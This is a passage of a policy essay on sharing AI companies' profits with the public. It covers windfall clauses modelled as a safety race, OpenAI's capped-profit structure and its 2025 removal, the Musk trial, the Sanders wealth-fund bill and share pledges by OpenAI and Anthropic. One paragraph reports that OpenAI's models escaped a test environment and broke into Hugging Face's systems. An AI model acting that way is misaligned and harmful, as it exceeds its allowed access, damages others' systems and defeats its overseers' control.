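That condition is fairly demanding. Losing to a safe rival is worth 0.5 in this example, so a firm that sees no difference between giving the prize away and losing it to a competitor has a donation enmity of 0.5 and would refuse to sign. The clause becomes more attractive as more firms join the race. With μ and e unchanged, the formulas in Bova and colleagues give the following values.

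| Number of firms | Average safety without a clause | Expected payoff without a clause | Highest donation enmity at which firms gain by pledging everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.77 | 0.58 | 0.42 |
| 3 | 0.68 | 0.46 | 0.54 |
| 5 | 0.55 | 0.33 | 0.67 |

With three or more firms, even the firm that refused above would sign. Higher enmity has a similar effect, as does a lower μ, which leaves the firms closer together.

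These benefits come from much larger pledges than the original formula would require. A clause would have to take most of the winner's profit to make a race much safer, but under that formula the $5 trillion firm gives away just under 10 percent. If both firms in the two-firm example pledged that share and had a donation enmity of 0.3, average safety would rise only from 77 to 79 percent.

The clause would also have to cover every serious competitor. A firm that stays out still benefits when others become more careful, so each would prefer to let the rest sign. Bova and colleagues therefore propose that the clause take effect only if all rivals have joined. This removes the advantage of holding out, but it also lets a single refusal stop the arrangement, and a laboratory run by a foreign government might well refuse.

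The original proposal has no such condition, so signatories risk losing investors to a competitor that has promised nothing. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest that a signatory could pay its obligations in shares and offer new investors a class of stock with a prior claim on the windfall. However, any windfall these investors claim first would leave less for the public.

### Signing before or after a leader emerges

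In the main example, the firms agree to the clause before they know who is ahead, which the paper calls an early clause. A late clause is agreed after all the firms have learned each other's capability. In a close race, even the leader has good reason to sign at that point.

Suppose the leader is ahead by 0.2 and chooses a safety level of 0.4, and both firms have a donation enmity of 0.3. A pledge of about 68 percent of the prize is then enough to make the leader choose complete safety. The leader's payoff doubles from 0.40 to 0.80, and the loser's rises from 0.20 to 0.64. The leader gives up most of the prize but no longer runs a 60 percent risk of losing everything.

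From results like this, Bova and colleagues conclude that an early clause is credible, because firms would have no incentive to leave it mid-race. This is true in close races but not when the leader has a comfortable head start. In 56 percent of races in the two-firm example, the leader is ahead by at least 0.5 and would be completely safe without any clause, so a pledge can only cost it money. Some leaders with smaller leads would also be safe enough to prefer racing without a full pledge. At a donation enmity of 0.3, the leader would rather cancel a full pledge in about two-thirds of races.

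Some of these leading firms would accept a smaller pledge, and the paper says that the firm in front will want to weaken a strong early clause. But a leading firm that is already safe has no reason to accept even a smaller pledge. Any early clause would therefore need to penalize leaving, or prevent it, from the day the firms sign.

### After the race is over

Once a firm has won and avoided disaster, its reason for signing is gone. It gets 1 if it breaks its promise and 1 − τ × (donation enmity) if it keeps it, which is 0.7 with a full pledge (τ = 1) and a donation enmity of 0.3. The model explains why firms might stay in the agreement during the race, but it assumes that the winner pays afterwards.

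Bova and colleagues recognise that this is the larger worry about credibility. They reply that firms would gain so much from a working clause that they have a powerful incentive to find ways to make it binding. This is reasonable before the race, when every firm wants its rivals to believe its promise. The winner no longer needs them to believe it, so whatever makes the promise binding must already be in place and still work against a far richer firm.

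Doubts about payment would also weaken the clause from the start. In the model, if the winner has a one in four chance of honouring a full pledge, that pledge has the same effect as a certain pledge of 25 percent. In the close race above, it raises the leader's safety only from 40 to 49 percent, which still leaves a more than even chance of disaster. If everyone trusted the winner to pay, a full pledge would raise safety to 100 percent.

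### Why not just tax the profits?

Governments already tax profits without needing a firm's consent. They have strong powers to collect, and voters can remove them if they waste the money. O'Keefe and colleagues accept that taxation might be better overall and do not want a clause to replace it. They favour a clause partly because it needs only the agreement of a few firms, while tax reform needs a political majority. In 2020 they thought it politically unrealistic to tax AI profits and share the money around the world. They also expected taxation to become harder once a firm had enormous sums to spend on lobbying.

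They also argue that the companies most likely to earn a windfall are in a few countries, so a national tax would mainly help the people who live there. A contract can direct money anywhere, including to places where AI has destroyed jobs but no company is large enough to tax. If a good global tax did appear, it could replace some or all of what a signatory owes. They suggest that an independent international body could decide when a tax is good enough to do this.

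The point about borders has held up better than the one about politics. In July 2026, President Trump hinted that American AI companies might make a "contribution" to the public (Chow, 2026, *Trump hints at public 'contribution' from US AI firms, sparking speculation*). OpenAI's *new policy ideas for the intelligence age* includes a study by the Tax Foundation, a think tank, of how to tax an economy that uses much more AI. Sharing the gains has become an ordinary political subject in Washington. But the contribution under discussion was for Americans, so a village in Azerbaijan would get nothing from it.

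The lobbying argument is weaker, because a firm rich enough to defeat a tax bill could also afford to fight a contract. O'Keefe and colleagues concede that the risks are comparable. If the firm did resist, a tax authority would be harder to fight than a charity holding a contract.

Some economists object to both profit taxes and windfall clauses. They argue that taxes on company profits fall partly on workers and on shareholders who aren't rich, so it would be better to tax wealthy shareholders directly. O'Keefe and colleagues admit that a windfall clause has the same flaw, but they point out that only a few firms could ever earn a windfall, so it is easier to get promises from those firms than from everyone who might become rich by owning them.

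For a bargain over power, a windfall clause differs from a tax mainly in who can change the terms. A legislature can raise a tax at any time, which protects the public but gives a controller no assurance about how much it will keep. A contract fixes the firm's share in advance, much as a pact would. But a windfall clause binds only the firm and its distributor, so the firm could pay everything it had promised and still face a new tax on the rest.

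### What developers have promised so far

No AI developer is known to have signed a windfall clause. OpenAI's profit cap, which it has since removed, was similar. The most similar promise of 2026 came from Anthropic, shortly before its planned stock market listing. According to Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026), the company will commit 5 percent of its shares to a new fund if its stockholders approve. The board may add another 2 percent for every 50 percent rise in the company's value above a set baseline. If each rise is measured from the last, a tenfold increase in value would allow five additions, which could bring the fund's stake to 15 percent.

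At a valuation close to $1 trillion, 5 percent is nearly $50 billion, far more than any company would owe today under the windfall formula. The stake also grows with the company's value, as O'Keefe later preferred. Anthropic says that roughly 20 percent of its shares in total will serve the public good, but Token Runner's *Five Percent, If* (2026) explains that the other 15 percent comes from existing pledges by the co-founders and staff and from the company's matching programme.

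Unlike a windfall clause, the plan has no independent distributor. Anthropic will own the fund outright, and the board can decide not to add the later shares. Pollard and Grantham-Philips report that the company has not decided how the fund will make donations or who will receive them. Brian Mittendorf, an accounting professor at Ohio State University, told them that the announcement was more an intention than an action. The AI researcher Gary Marcus complained that Anthropic was seeking public favour while "still holding control".

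Early promises of this kind sometimes lead to payments. Google announced before its 2004 listing that it would give about 1 percent of its equity and profits to a foundation, and it followed through the next year. But Google was promising a small share of wealth it could already foresee, when it still needed the goodwill of investors and regulators.

Work on how to distribute the money from a windfall clause has gone further than work on how firms would pay it. In 2020, O'Keefe and colleagues sketched possible distributors, including a "Windfall Trust" with every living person as an equal beneficiary. In the interview with the Future of Life Institute, O'Keefe suggested splitting it into separate trusts for every 100,000 people or so, which would mean about 80,000 trusts. Beneficiaries could hold the trustees to account and might have an equal say in how their trust is run.

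The sketch also allows the trust to offer to buy the firm or its AI, which would return some of the pledged money to investors. O'Keefe and colleagues include this to make the plan more attractive to companies. It is also the only part of their proposal that could give the public control as well as income, though the owners would have to agree to sell.

There is now a nonprofit called the Windfall Trust, which Future of Life Institute's *The Windfall Trust* describes as a global safety net for people who lose their jobs to AI. In the Foresight Institute talk *Windfall Trust*, Anna Yelizarova presented a plan to hold money paid under the clause on behalf of all humanity and distribute it as a basic income. The poorest people would receive it first, and the guaranteed minimum would rise over time.

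The organisation has since taken on a broader role. Cheng's *Windfall Trust* describes its purpose as guiding society through the economic transition to AI, and Windfall Trust's *Introducing the Windfall Policy Atlas* presents a guide to policies that governments could use if AI disrupts their economies. The organisation is also setting up national working groups, with support from OpenAI. No firm has yet signed a windfall clause, so the practical work has moved toward helping governments prepare for a windfall.

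## Capped profits: OpenAI's limit on investor returns and its removal

Unlike the windfall clause, the profit cap was adopted by a leading developer, OpenAI. It lasted more than six years, but OpenAI removed it in October 2025 while still losing money, so there were never any profits above the cap to share.

### How the cap worked

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit with a mission to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity. It defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. The founders hoped to fund the research with donations, but computing soon became too expensive for that. OpenAI's *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025) states that GPT-3, in 2020, took over 17,000 times as much computing power as GPT-1 had two years earlier.

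In March 2019 OpenAI set up a subsidiary that could raise money from investors and give employees a financial stake. The nonprofit's board controlled the subsidiary, which OpenAI (2019) called a "capped-profit" company. Investors and employees had the first claim on profits, up to a limit that each negotiated in advance. For investors in the first round, the limit was 100 times their investment. The nonprofit owned everything above those limits, and it also held a capped stake in return for the assets it moved into the subsidiary.

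TechCrunch illustrated the rule with an investment of $10 million, which could return at most $1 billion. If the investor's claim would be worth $3 billion without the cap, the investor would get $1 billion and the nonprofit would get the other $2 billion. If the claim were worth only $800 million, the investor would keep all of it. If it were worth $30 billion, the nonprofit would get $29 billion.

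For an investor, the cap works like a tax of zero up to the limit and 100 percent above it. O'Keefe and colleagues avoided such a high rate in the windfall clause because they wanted a firm to always gain from earning more. The problem was smaller at OpenAI because the nonprofit that controlled the company would also collect the surplus, so it still had a reason to earn it.

The 2019 rules also limited investors' influence over decisions. Only a minority of the nonprofit's board members could hold a financial stake in the company. Only members without a stake could vote on decisions where investors' interests might conflict with the mission, including whether to pay investors at all. Investors agreed in writing that OpenAI had no obligation to make a profit and could reinvest all its cash in research.

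### How firm the limit was

OpenAI warned from the start that it "may update our implementation as the world changes". It expected investors in later rounds to accept lower multiples because they would be taking less risk. Fortune (2019) reported that later investors would have different caps, and that Microsoft, which invested that July, was not part of the first round. The 100x cap therefore never applied to the whole company. The online post *Info on OpenAI's "profit cap"* suggests thinking of OpenAI as a company that tended to negotiate profit caps with its investors.

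The same post cites 2023 reports in *The Information* and *The Economist* that the cap would rise by 20 percent a year from 2025, a change OpenAI had not publicly acknowledged. The $1 billion limit in the example would pass $3 billion after seven rises, and the investor could then keep the entire $3 billion claim. After 20 rises the limit would be about $38 billion, or 3,800 times the original investment. Few investments grow by 20 percent a year for decades, so over time the cap would have affected investors only if the company grew exceptionally fast.

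### From the 2024 plan to the final deal

In September 2024, news broke that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, planned to take control away from the nonprofit and receive billions of dollars in shares, according to Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure*. OpenAI later argued that it had to restructure to raise the capital it needed, and that a successful company would leave the nonprofit better funded.

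Investors were pressing for the change too. SoftBank, a Japanese investment group, agreed in March 2025 to lead a $40 billion investment, but the total could fall to $20 billion if OpenAI had not restructured by the end of the year. In their letter that May, OpenAI's lawyers wrote that the funding the company had secured depended on near-term changes to its structure.

The attorneys general of Delaware, where OpenAI is registered, and California, where it is based, could object to the transaction because both supervise charities. According to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), the state's attorney general represents the beneficiaries of a Delaware nonprofit, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity". Attorney General Kathy Jennings began a review in October 2024 and hired outside lawyers and the investment bank Moelis to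 analyse the transaction.

Other charities wanted the states to go further. A coalition of more than 60 California nonprofits asked the attorneys general to make OpenAI transfer its assets to an independent nonprofit, according to LAist. It cited as a precedent Blue Cross of California, a health insurer that began as a nonprofit, moved assets into a for-profit subsidiary in the 1990s and ended up giving two foundations more than $3 billion in stock. OpenAI's lawyers rejected a similar comparison in a petition to California, arguing that those cases rested on laws specific to health care and that OpenAI's nonprofit was not converting into anything.

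In May 2025, after pressure from both attorneys general, OpenAI dropped the most controversial part of the plan and announced that the nonprofit would keep control. It still planned to remove the cap. OpenAI completed the restructuring, which it called a recapitalization, on 28 October 2025.

The subsidiary became a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh shareholders' interests alongside a stated public purpose and the people the company affects. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the nonprofit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, held 26 percent at that point, worth about $130 billion. Microsoft held roughly 27 percent, and current and former employees and other investors held the remaining 47 percent. All of them now own ordinary stock with no limit on its returns. Altman reportedly took no shares.

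The foundation also received a warrant, a right to obtain more shares later at a set price. It pays off if OpenAI's share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years, which requires average growth of about 17 percent a year. The further the price is above that threshold, the more shares the foundation gets. OpenAI has not published the formula.

### What the states obtained

The states allowed OpenAI to remove the cap but obtained detailed terms on control. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) centers on a special class of shares, Class N, which only the foundation holds. These shares give it the sole power to appoint the company's directors and the power to remove them. The company also needs the foundation's written approval to change its mission, sell its main assets or, except in some acquisitions, create other shares that vote on directors.

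On questions of safety and security, the directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. The foundation's Safety and Security Committee can order the company to reduce a risk or halt a release, even if the company's own risk thresholds would allow the release. The committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, may attend the company's board meetings but cannot be a board member. The company must report publicly on its mission at least once a year, and the foundation must give California 21 days' notice before agreeing to a change of control.

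On paper this is shared governance, because the foundation owns about a quarter of the shares and has binding power over the most important decisions. But almost the same people run both organisations. In September 2026, all of the foundation's ten directors except Kolter were also directors of the company. If the foundation's board used its power to replace the company's directors, most of its members would lose their own seats on the company's board.

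An earlier attempt to use the nonprofit's authority had failed. In November 2023 its board removed Altman as chief executive, but nearly all of OpenAI's employees backed his return, and he was soon reinstated. Petitioners in California later argued that the employees were protecting the value of their stakes, which the company's lawyers denied. Whatever the employees' motive, the board had the legal right to dismiss Altman but could not make the decision last once the people who build OpenAI's systems opposed it.

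### What the nonprofit gave up

A simple comparison shows how much the change could cost the nonprofit. Let W be the value of the whole company and K the most that everyone else could collect under their caps. Under the old structure, the nonprofit gets W − K if the company is worth more than K, and nothing if it is worth less. Under the new one it gets 0.26W, leaving aside the warrant. The two are equal when

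W − K = 0.26W, or W ≈ 1.35K

The table assumes that K is $1 trillion.

| Value of the company | Nonprofit's claim under the cap | Value of a 26% share |
|---|---|---|
| $0.5 trillion | nothing | $0.13 trillion |
| $1 trillion | nothing | $0.26 trillion |
| $1.35 trillion | $0.35 trillion | $0.35 trillion |
| $2 trillion | $1 trillion | $0.52 trillion |
| $10 trillion | $9 trillion | $2.6 trillion |

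The foundation does better under the share deal if OpenAI is only a very successful company, and far worse if it becomes one of the largest economic forces in the world. (The zeros are slightly too harsh, since the nonprofit's own capped stake would have been worth something.)

In October 2025 nobody knew how much OpenAI would eventually be worth, and its market value of about $500 billion doesn't settle whether the exchange was fair. If that price reflected equal chances that the company would be worth $1 trillion or nothing, the nonprofit's claim under the cap would be worthless and its 26 percent share would be worth $130 billion. If the price instead reflected a 5 percent chance of $10 trillion and a 95 percent chance of nothing, the share would still be worth $130 billion, but the old claim would be worth $450 billion on average. The fairness of the exchange therefore depends on how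 much of OpenAI's value came from a small chance of enormous success.

K is also uncertain. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Moves To Complete Potentially The Largest Theft In Human History*, cites an estimate of about $272 billion by the financial columnist Matt Levine. At that figure, the nonprofit's old claim is worth more than its new one once the company's value passes $368 billion, which it already had. Even if the caps rose by 20 percent a year for 15 years, K would reach about $4.2 trillion, and the nonprofit would receive $5.8 trillion of a $10 trillion company.

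Mowshowitz thinks Levine's estimate was too low, however, and K would have kept growing as OpenAI raised money. The company raised another $122 billion in March 2026, which alone would have added almost $1 trillion to K if those investors had accepted a cap of eight times their investment. The more capital a company needs, the less a cap leaves for the public, unless later investors accept much lower multiples.

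The warrant returns some of what the nonprofit lost in the best outcomes, but probably not most of it. In the last row of the table, it would have to raise the foundation's holding from 26 to 90 percent to match the nonprofit's old claim. OpenAI says only that the foundation is positioned to be the largest single long-term beneficiary of its success, and a holding slightly larger than Microsoft's would be enough for that.

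### Whether the cap had to go

Critics say the public lost most in the situation the cap was designed for, in which OpenAI makes enormous profits. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, had said that if the company succeeded in creating far more value than any existing firm, "all but a fraction" would go back to the world. Mowshowitz argues that most of OpenAI's potential profit lies in futures where it makes more than $1 trillion. He estimates that the nonprofit lost more than $250 billion, and perhaps more than $500 billion.

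The journalist Garrison Lovely, whom Mowshowitz quotes, used an economist's model to imagine OpenAI at a value of $30.9 trillion. Microsoft would have received less than 1 percent of that under the old caps, while its 27 percent stake would be worth more than $8 trillion. Mowshowitz calls the calculation silly as a forecast, partly because of diminishing returns, but it does show that investors such as Microsoft gain from removing the cap if the technology turns out as OpenAI hopes.

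The change also weakens any effect the cap had on competition. In the race model of Bova and colleagues, firms take fewer risks when the winner has promised to give away most of the prize. With the cap K at $1 trillion, OpenAI's investors would have given up 90 percent of a $10 trillion prize. The foundation's share is now 26 percent. Even under the cap, though, a promise by a single firm would have done little to reduce the risks its rivals took.

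OpenAI's first defence is that it needs capital to compete. Its lawyers pointed out that Meta planned to spend up to $65 billion on AI in 2025, and Google $75 billion. They wrote that many potential investors had declined to invest in OpenAI because it could not offer ordinary shares that were easy to understand. If OpenAI fell behind, they argued, AGI might end up with companies that had no charitable mission. On this view, a large claim on a company's profits is worth very little if the company falls behind its competitors.

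The company also argued that the nonprofit would keep control and gain money it could use soon. In *Built to benefit everyone*, Taylor (2025), the chair of OpenAI's board, writes that the nonprofit now has a direct path to major resources before AGI arrives. Taylor also announces an initial commitment of $25 billion to health research and to making society more resilient to AI. The nonprofit had started 2025 with only about $14 million on hand, and under the cap it might have waited decades for a surplus.

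The need to raise capital is a good reason to offer new investors uncapped shares, but a much weaker reason to lift the caps on existing investors, whose money, as Mowshowitz points out, was already in the company. Some of them could apparently have asked for it back if the restructuring failed, but he doubts that anyone who had invested at a valuation below $200 billion would want a refund when the company was valued at $500 billion. OpenAI could have kept the old caps and sold new shares without caps. That would have been more complicated and might have made a stock market listing harder, but it would have preserved part of the nonprofit's claim.

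Mowshowitz is less critical of the terms on control. He writes that they matter more than the foundation's share of the profits if they last, but he worries that they won't, because an organisation that gives up its financial rights often later loses its control rights too.

### The lawsuit, the listing and the foundation's stake

Elon Musk, who helped found OpenAI and gave it $38 million in its early years, had sued the company, Altman and Brockman for abandoning its charitable purpose. In February 2025 he also led a $97.4 billion bid for the nonprofit. OpenAI's lawyers called the bid a sham meant to disrupt the company's fundraising.

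The case went to trial in Oakland in spring 2026. On 18 May, after three weeks of testimony and two hours of deliberation, a nine-person jury found that Musk had sued too late. The jury was only advisory, as OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) notes, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted its finding the same day. According to Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026), she dismissed the claims of breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment as untimely, and Musk's lawyer reserved the right to appeal.

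Musk also accused Microsoft of helping OpenAI break its promise by investing $10 billion in 2023. That claim failed for the same reason, according to the Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission*. The deadline for a claim of breach of charitable trust was three years. The court therefore never decided whether OpenAI had been free to abandon its original structure. The verdict suggests that such promises can be hard to enforce, because a company can move away from them gradually and the period for suing may have passed by the time the change is obvious.

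The trial produced some of the best evidence on whether the foundation's control is real. Kolter testified that his committee had twice formally asked to delay a model, had caused other delays by requesting more information, and had met no resistance. Not For Private Gain's *Sept. 2026 Update* (2026), by a group of critics who monitor the agreements with the states, treats this as encouraging. But Taylor, who chairs both boards, described the foundation in court as a "grantmaking organization" and the company as the part that ensures safety.

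A more serious challenge came in July 2026, when OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, an AI platform. The critics could not find out whether the committee had known about earlier failures of the same kind. They also found no sign that the foundation employed anyone to help it oversee the company. The foundation had not yet named a second director who would serve only on its own board, which the states required it to do by late October.

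OpenAI is now preparing to list its shares, which would have been difficult under its old structure. *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages* (Wehner, 2026) reported in June that the company had filed confidential paperwork with the US financial regulator but had not decided on a date. In August, OpenAI's finance chief told employees that the company would be public in 2027 or sooner.

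Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026) quotes a New York Times report on the foundation's tax filing for the end of 2025. The foundation held about $140.2 billion in shares and rights to another $26.8 billion, which are probably the warrant, making it the largest charity in the United States by estimated assets. It gave about $41 million in grants in 2025, and in March 2026 it planned to spend at least $1 billion over the following year, less than 1 percent of its assets.

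The foundation's percentage stake has probably fallen since the recapitalization. Not For Private Gain estimates that it shrank from 26 to 22.3 percent if the $122 billion raised in March 2026 all went into new shares. At that round's $852 billion valuation, the smaller stake was worth about $190 billion. Each further sale of new shares will reduce the percentage unless the foundation buys enough of them.

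### Who could change the promise

OpenAI made its promise to humanity, but the only parties to the contracts were the company, its investors and employees, and the nonprofit. Investors and employees stood to gain from removing the limit on their own returns. That left the nonprofit's board to defend the public's claim, and it approved the new terms unanimously. Altman sat on that board while running the company, and nearly all of the board's members became directors of the new corporation.

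The windfall clause's distributor would have a similar role and could presumably agree to release the firm from its debt. OpenAI's history suggests that it is important for the distributor to be separate from the firm. The people who can waive a claim should not also run the company that owes the money, and preferably they should lose something themselves if they waive it.

Only the attorneys general could bargain with OpenAI from outside. They used this leverage to preserve the nonprofit's control, which the company had intended to end, but they accepted the loss of the cap. Jennings had to represent all of humanity, but she answers to the voters of Delaware. California's agreement opens with several paragraphs about jobs and growth in the state, and its first term is that OpenAI will keep its headquarters there. State officials can care about people elsewhere, but they have little to lose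 politically if those people's share of the profits shrinks.

The promises about control are now harder to change than the cap was, because California is a party to them and neither side can end the agreement alone. The foundation's board can still give up its Class N shares. It would presumably have to notify California 21 days in advance, since this would change who controls the company, but the agreement gives the state no veto. To stop the change, an attorney general would have to rely on general powers over charities.

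The foundation's income has less protection. None of the agreement's 28 paragraphs sets a minimum for the foundation's stake or mentions the warrant, so both depend on ordinary charity law and on the board that gave up the cap. When OpenAI suggested in 2026 that AI companies give the US government 5 percent of their shares, it did not make clear whether its own contribution would come from the foundation's holding.

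## Public shareholdings in AI companies

OpenAI's foundation gave up its claim on profits above the cap and took ordinary shares instead. Most later proposals also use shares, which have value as soon as they are transferred, even if the company is years away from a profit. Shares can also carry votes, so they could give the public an income, control or both.

In June 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, introduced a bill that would put half of every large American AI company into a public fund. OpenAI, Anthropic and President Trump have proposed smaller or vaguer plans. As of early December, no AI developer is known to have handed over shares under these plans, but the US government has owned part of the chipmaker Intel since 2025.

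| Arrangement | Size of the stake | Who votes the shares | Who receives the money | What the company gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sanders's bill | 50% of each large AI company | A federal commission | Americans, as Congress decides | Nothing |
| OpenAI's offer | Up to 5% of OpenAI, with similar gifts from rivals | Not announced | Americans | Goodwill in Washington |
| Trump's idea | Not announced | Not announced | Americans | Not announced |
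| Anthropic's fund | 5% of Anthropic, perhaps more later | Probably nobody | Recipients that Anthropic chooses | Public goodwill |
| Intel stake | 9.9% of Intel | The government, which mostly has to side with Intel's board | The US Treasury | $8.9 billion and easier grant terms |

### What "50 percent" means in the Sanders bill

In *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies*, Sanders argues that AI companies built their models from the books, songs, code and conversations of millions of people, mostly without permission or payment. He concludes that the public should share in the wealth, as Alaskans share in their state's oil revenue. By the same reasoning, a novelist in Nigeria whose work trained the models also has a claim, but the bill would pay only Americans.

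The levy would apply to any company that takes in more than $200 million a year from AI data centres, AI hardware, advanced robotics or very large AI models. The company would pay in shares, starting about 90 days after the bill became law.

A 50 percent tax on stock could mean two different things. If a company with 100 shares issues 50 new ones to the fund, there are now 150 shares and the fund owns a third of the company. But under the text of the U.S. Senate's *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, the Treasury must hold 50 percent of all the shares immediately after the payment, and every share it receives must be new. The company therefore has to issue 100 shares, as many as already exist. In general, a company with N shares that wants to give the fund a fraction f of the total must issue

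N × f ÷ (1 − f)

| New shares for every 100 existing | Fund's holding | Earlier owners' holding |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4.8% | 95.2% |
| 50 | 33.3% | 66.7% |
| 100 | 50% | 50% |
| 150 | 60% | 40% |

The earlier owners keep all their shares, but each share now represents half as much of the company. A company that underpaid would face a penalty that seems meant to raise the fund's holding to 60 percent. A flat $1 million penalty applies only to failing to file the tax return, and it would be negligible for a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars.

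Sanders calls the levy a one-time tax, but a company would have to give the fund another share for each new share it issued to an investor or employee. This would keep the fund's stake at 50 percent but make new capital expensive. Suppose a company is worth $1 trillion after the levy and sells $100 billion of new shares at a fair price. It is now worth $1.1 trillion, and the fund's half has grown from $500 billion to $550 billion. The new investors hold $100 billion, which leaves the earlier private owners with $450 billion, or $50 billion less than before. They would break even only if every dollar invested added two dollars to the company's value.

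OpenAI raised $122 billion in March 2026 alone, so the rule would soon affect the largest developers and give them a strong reason to borrow instead of selling shares.

Companies that also have non-AI businesses, such as Google and Amazon, would have to separate their AI operations within 90 days. The separated AI company could not share directors with a non-AI company or belong to one, which seems to rule out Microsoft's stake of roughly 27 percent in OpenAI. Ninety days is very little time. AT&T took almost two years to split off its local telephone companies after agreeing to do so in January 1982.

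### Where $1,000 a person would come from

In *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, Sen. Bernie Sanders's office estimates that a 5 percent annual dividend could pay every American more than $1,000. The arithmetic is right, since 5 percent of $7 trillion is $350 billion, or about $1,020 for each of roughly 342 million people, before the costs of running the fund.

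Most of the $7 trillion fund would have to come from companies other than the AI developers Sanders usually names. Half of OpenAI and half of Anthropic were together worth about $0.9 trillion at their 2026 valuations, enough to pay each person about $135 a year. To reach $7 trillion, the fund would need half of companies worth $14 trillion in total, so the estimate must also include businesses that make AI chips or own large data centres.

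It is less clear how the fund would get the cash. The bill bars any payment that would require the fund to sell shares, so its regular income would be dividends. Because the fund would own only half of each company, the companies would have to pay out $700 billion a year for it to receive $350 billion. That total is more than five times Apple's pre-tax profit in 2025, and OpenAI was still losing money in late 2026. The fund's managers could presumably choose to sell some shares, but every sale would reduce the public's votes.

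Citizens would also have no legal right to the $1,000. The bill allows Congress to spend 5 percent of the fund's value each year on direct payments, health care, education, housing and the environment, but Congress would decide in later laws how much to spend and how to divide it. It could make no direct payments in a given year, or spend nothing at all.

### What the public could decide with half the votes

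The fund would receive each class of share in the same proportions as the existing owners hold them, so a company could not give it only non-voting stock, and founders could not rely on special shares to keep control. The founder in the earlier example, who won every ballot with 26 of the 50 voting shares, would have 26 out of 100, and the fund would have 50. At OpenAI, the fund would apparently also get half of the Class N shares, which now give the foundation the sole power to appoint directors.

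With exactly half the votes, the fund could block any proposal that needed a majority, but it could not pass one if every other shareholder voted against it. In practice many small shareholders never vote, so the fund would usually win.

An Independent Commission for Democratic AI would cast the fund's votes and choose people to sit on company boards. Its seven members would serve five-year terms and could not own shares in AI companies. The bill gives the commission five goals: worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, environmental sustainability and financial solvency. The directors it chose could pursue these goals at the expense of profit, and other shareholders could not sue them for it.

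This would be shared governance in the full sense, and a public director could ask who gives an AI system its instructions. But another clause bars the commission from using its votes in competing companies in any way that coordinates their "competitive conduct". Sanders wants the public to be able to slow AI down. A company that slows down alone may lose to its rivals, as in the race model of Bova and colleagues. Slowing all of them at once would be one of the most useful things a common owner could do, but an agreement to do so could count as coordination. The commission might still be able to demand the same safety test from every company, depending on how courts read the clause.

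The bill would give the public both income and control, but it isn't a pact, because it would neither require the owners' consent nor give them anything in return. Some owners might have accepted similar terms in a negotiation. In the earlier illustration, with a 90 percent chance that others keep their word, a controller who doesn't value control would accept half of the profit if their chance of staying dominant was 45 percent or less. But the bill contains no promise that Congress won't take more later, so an owner who feared a second levy would want a larger share.

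Roll Call (2026) judged in June that the bill was unlikely to become law while Republicans controlled Congress. The bill will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027, and Sanders would then have to reintroduce it.

### Shares as a gift

OpenAI's proposal is much smaller and would be voluntary. In April 2026 the company suggested a Public Wealth Fund that would invest in AI developers and in businesses that adopt their technology, and distribute the returns directly to citizens. WBOC's *Anthropic AI Disruptions* reports that Sam Altman also met Sanders to discuss public ownership.

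In early July, news outlets reported that OpenAI had discussed giving the US government 5 percent of its shares. The Irish Times' *OpenAI proposes handing Trump administration 5% stake* (2026) described the talks as early. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Proposes Handing Over Up To 5% Stake To US Government* put the stake at 1 to 5 percent and said discussions with White House officials had lasted more than a year. *OpenAI Proposed Donating 5% of Its Shares to a US Sovereign Wealth Fund* (Sizov, 2026), a Ukrainian summary of the Financial Times story, said other AI companies would give similar stakes under the proposal. A formal deal would probably need approval from Congress.

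Five percent of OpenAI was worth about $43 billion at its March valuation, or $125 for each American. A fund that paid out 5 percent of that each year would give each person about $6. The payment would rise if the company grew or if other companies also gave shares, but even a tenfold increase would bring it to only about $60 a year. OpenAI has not announced who would vote the shares. If they carried ordinary voting rights, the government could use them to swing a close vote but could not block a proposal by itself.

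Trump has been enthusiastic about public shareholdings in AI companies but not specific. On 5 June 2026 he said that the government might take stakes in leading AI companies, and named OpenAI, Anthropic and Elon Musk's xAI, according to Tech Times' *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes In OpenAI* (2026). He described the public as becoming a partner of the companies. Later that month he was still promoting the idea, predicting that it would make Americans rich (Hale, 2026, *'It would make 'em rich'*). But Stan (2026), in *Trump eyes public stake in $850bn OpenAI as Sanders wants 50%*, found no legal mechanism for such a plan. In July Trump spoke of a "contribution" from AI companies without making clear whether he meant shares or money.

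Anthropic has supported public ownership in principle. The findings at the start of the Sanders bill quote Anthropic's suggestion that a sovereign wealth fund could spread the wealth and also "shape the sector's behavior", which would require some control. But Anthropic was not part of the plan under discussion in June, and Tech Times described the company as "sitting it out".

The fund Anthropic announced in October is different because the company will own it. Anthropic chose a limited liability company over a charity so that the fund could switch between donations to nonprofits and direct payments to particular groups, such as workers who lose their jobs to AI. It has promised not to use the shares for lobbying or political donations. Delaware law generally stops a company from voting its own shares through a subsidiary it controls, so the fund probably could not vote these shares. Outsiders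 might receive money but would have no say over the company or the fund. In late October the plan still needed stockholder approval, and according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Leaves Governance Open in 5% Share Fund Plan Ahead of IPO* (2026), Anthropic had not disclosed who would oversee the fund.

### The government's shares in Intel

The Intel deal shows that a government can take a public stake in a company without new legislation. In August 2025 the US government bought 433 million new Intel shares at $20.47 each, giving it 9.9 percent of the company. It paid with $8.9 billion that Intel was already due to receive under federal programmes to support chipmaking, in effect turning grants into an investment.

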